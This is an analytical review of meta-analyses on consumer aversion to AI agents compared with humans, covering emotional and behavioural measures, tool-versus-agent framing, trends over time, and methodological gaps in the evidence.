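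Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, interprets the reviews by Gelbrich and Zehnle as showing that AI's disadvantage is mainly emotional and perceptual. Zehnle's review supports this less clearly. The average disadvantage was largest for emotional responses (−0.31), but it was larger for behavioural responses (−0.22) than for judgements such as competence (−0.11). However, the researchers classed 131 results as behavioural responses and only 67 as measures of behaviour, so many of the 131 probably measured intentions.

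None of these reviews compares the same people's answers and actions in the same decision. Hüholt and Szech came closer by randomly making a donation decision real or hypothetical. People delegated to AI only slightly more when the decision was real.

### A tool to use or an agent to trust

Li and colleagues suggest that people consider whether AI is useful and easy to use when they see it as a tool, but also care about trust and control when they see it as an agent, something that seems to think and act for itself. The two views sometimes lead to opposite predictions, which the researchers compared with the results after accounting for other features of the studies.

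| Feature of the AI | Prediction if it seems a tool | Prediction if it seems an agent | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles many kinds of task | Higher acceptance | Lower acceptance | +0.28 |
| Costs money | Lower acceptance | Higher acceptance | +0.37 |
| Involves the user in its work | Lower acceptance | Higher acceptance | +0.05, not significant |
| Acts instead of advising | None | Lower acceptance | −0.34 |

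The preference for general-purpose AI fits the tool view, and the resistance to AI that acts fits the agent view. The apparent preference for paid AI comes from only eight results and depends heavily on a few of them. The researchers also didn't measure whether participants saw the AI as a tool or an agent, so we can't conclude that a change of view caused anyone to respond differently.

The last two rows of the table matter for how companies design approval steps. People seem to care whether the AI has the power to act, but involving them in its work made no clear difference. A booking agent that asks a traveller twenty questions and then buys a ticket without her approval involves her a lot but gives her little control. The result for involvement is consistent with Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's finding that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust its forecasts, because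 the measure of involvement included supplying data as well as changing what the AI does.

The other reviews mostly compare AI with a human. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) also includes cases in which a company added AI to a process that had not used it before. Across 468 results from 82,751 participants, customers responded less favourably to AI agents on average. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of Customer Reactions to AI Agent Implementation*, reached the same conclusion from 266 results. "AI agents" here means systems such as chatbots and recommendation algorithms, many of which cannot buy anything or send a message on a customer's behalf.

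Srinivasa Raja and colleagues attribute the aversion to prejudice against AI that enters areas people used to manage. But they also found that customers responded less negatively when they had information about the AI's performance, and more negatively in riskier industries. Both results would make sense without prejudice, since a cautious customer who knows little about a system has good reason to avoid it where mistakes are serious. A better test would be to give people equally good information about a human and an AI and see whether the aversion remained.

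### Whether aversion is fading

Zehnle and colleagues found much less aversion in recent studies. The average effect was −0.42 in studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those published from 2020 onwards. Judgements of how well AI performs went from −0.31 to 0.02, while behavioural responses changed less, from −0.32 to −0.19. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose, by about 0.02 a year. Gelbrich and colleagues found that responses improved for chatbots and algorithms but not for robots.

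The trend may partly reflect a change in what researchers study. If early experiments were more often about machines replacing doctors and later ones about product recommendations, the average would rise even if nobody's opinion had changed. Repeating an old experiment with the same wording would better test whether people have become more accepting.

The data give little support for the claims that resistance has declined steadily or that it has declined especially since ChatGPT and similar tools appeared in 2022. Both claims appear in *Not all AI is created equal*, an account of the research from Esade, a co-author's business school. Aversion was stronger in studies from 2010 to 2014 (−0.47) than in earlier ones (−0.33), although only 14 results are from before 2010. The newest studies date from 2023, and many of them probably took place before ChatGPT's release, so most of the decline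 seems to have come before the public had much experience of talking to capable AI.

### What the comparisons leave out

The five reviews all report negative or mixed averages, but they draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Gelbrich and colleagues searched the references of earlier meta-analyses, including the one by Zehnle and colleagues. Qin and colleagues included several of the best-known studies of algorithm aversion and appreciation. Li and colleagues left out unpublished work and lower-ranked journals, though their checks found little sign that missing results had distorted the average.

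Field evidence is scarce in some of the reviews. Only 21 of the 440 results analysed by Zehnle and colleagues came from field settings, and about 90% of the results came from studies that described the AI only in text. Li and colleagues included seven results from real-world settings. About a fifth of the studies analysed by Gelbrich and colleagues were field experiments, but most of those measured something other than behaviour.

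A larger problem for the study of delegation is that the usual comparison, between an AI and another person, leaves out the option of deciding for oneself, which many people will pay to keep. In the donation experiment by Hüholt and Szech, people delegated real decisions to an AI almost twice as often as to a stranger. A standard conversion turns this difference into a *d* of about 0.44, which a meta-analysis would count as a clear preference for AI. Yet most of those who could delegate to the AI made the decision themselves. A negative *d* can understate willingness to delegate, because someone who would rather have a human travel agent may still let software book her ticket if no human is available.

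The studies are also dated as a guide to how people will use AI agents. Qin and colleagues reviewed studies up to 2022, and Zehnle and Gelbrich reviewed studies up to 2023. In this research, "extensive autonomy" often meant a written description of an algorithm that made a decision, and few participants can have used software that could work for an hour and spend their money.

Zehnle and colleagues invite other researchers to add new results to a "living" version of their dataset, which could bring it up to date. But these meta-analyses average the difference between results for an automated system and results for a human, so they would still exclude much of the evidence about agents. For example, records of how often programmers let an agent run without approval have no matching figure for a human assistant.
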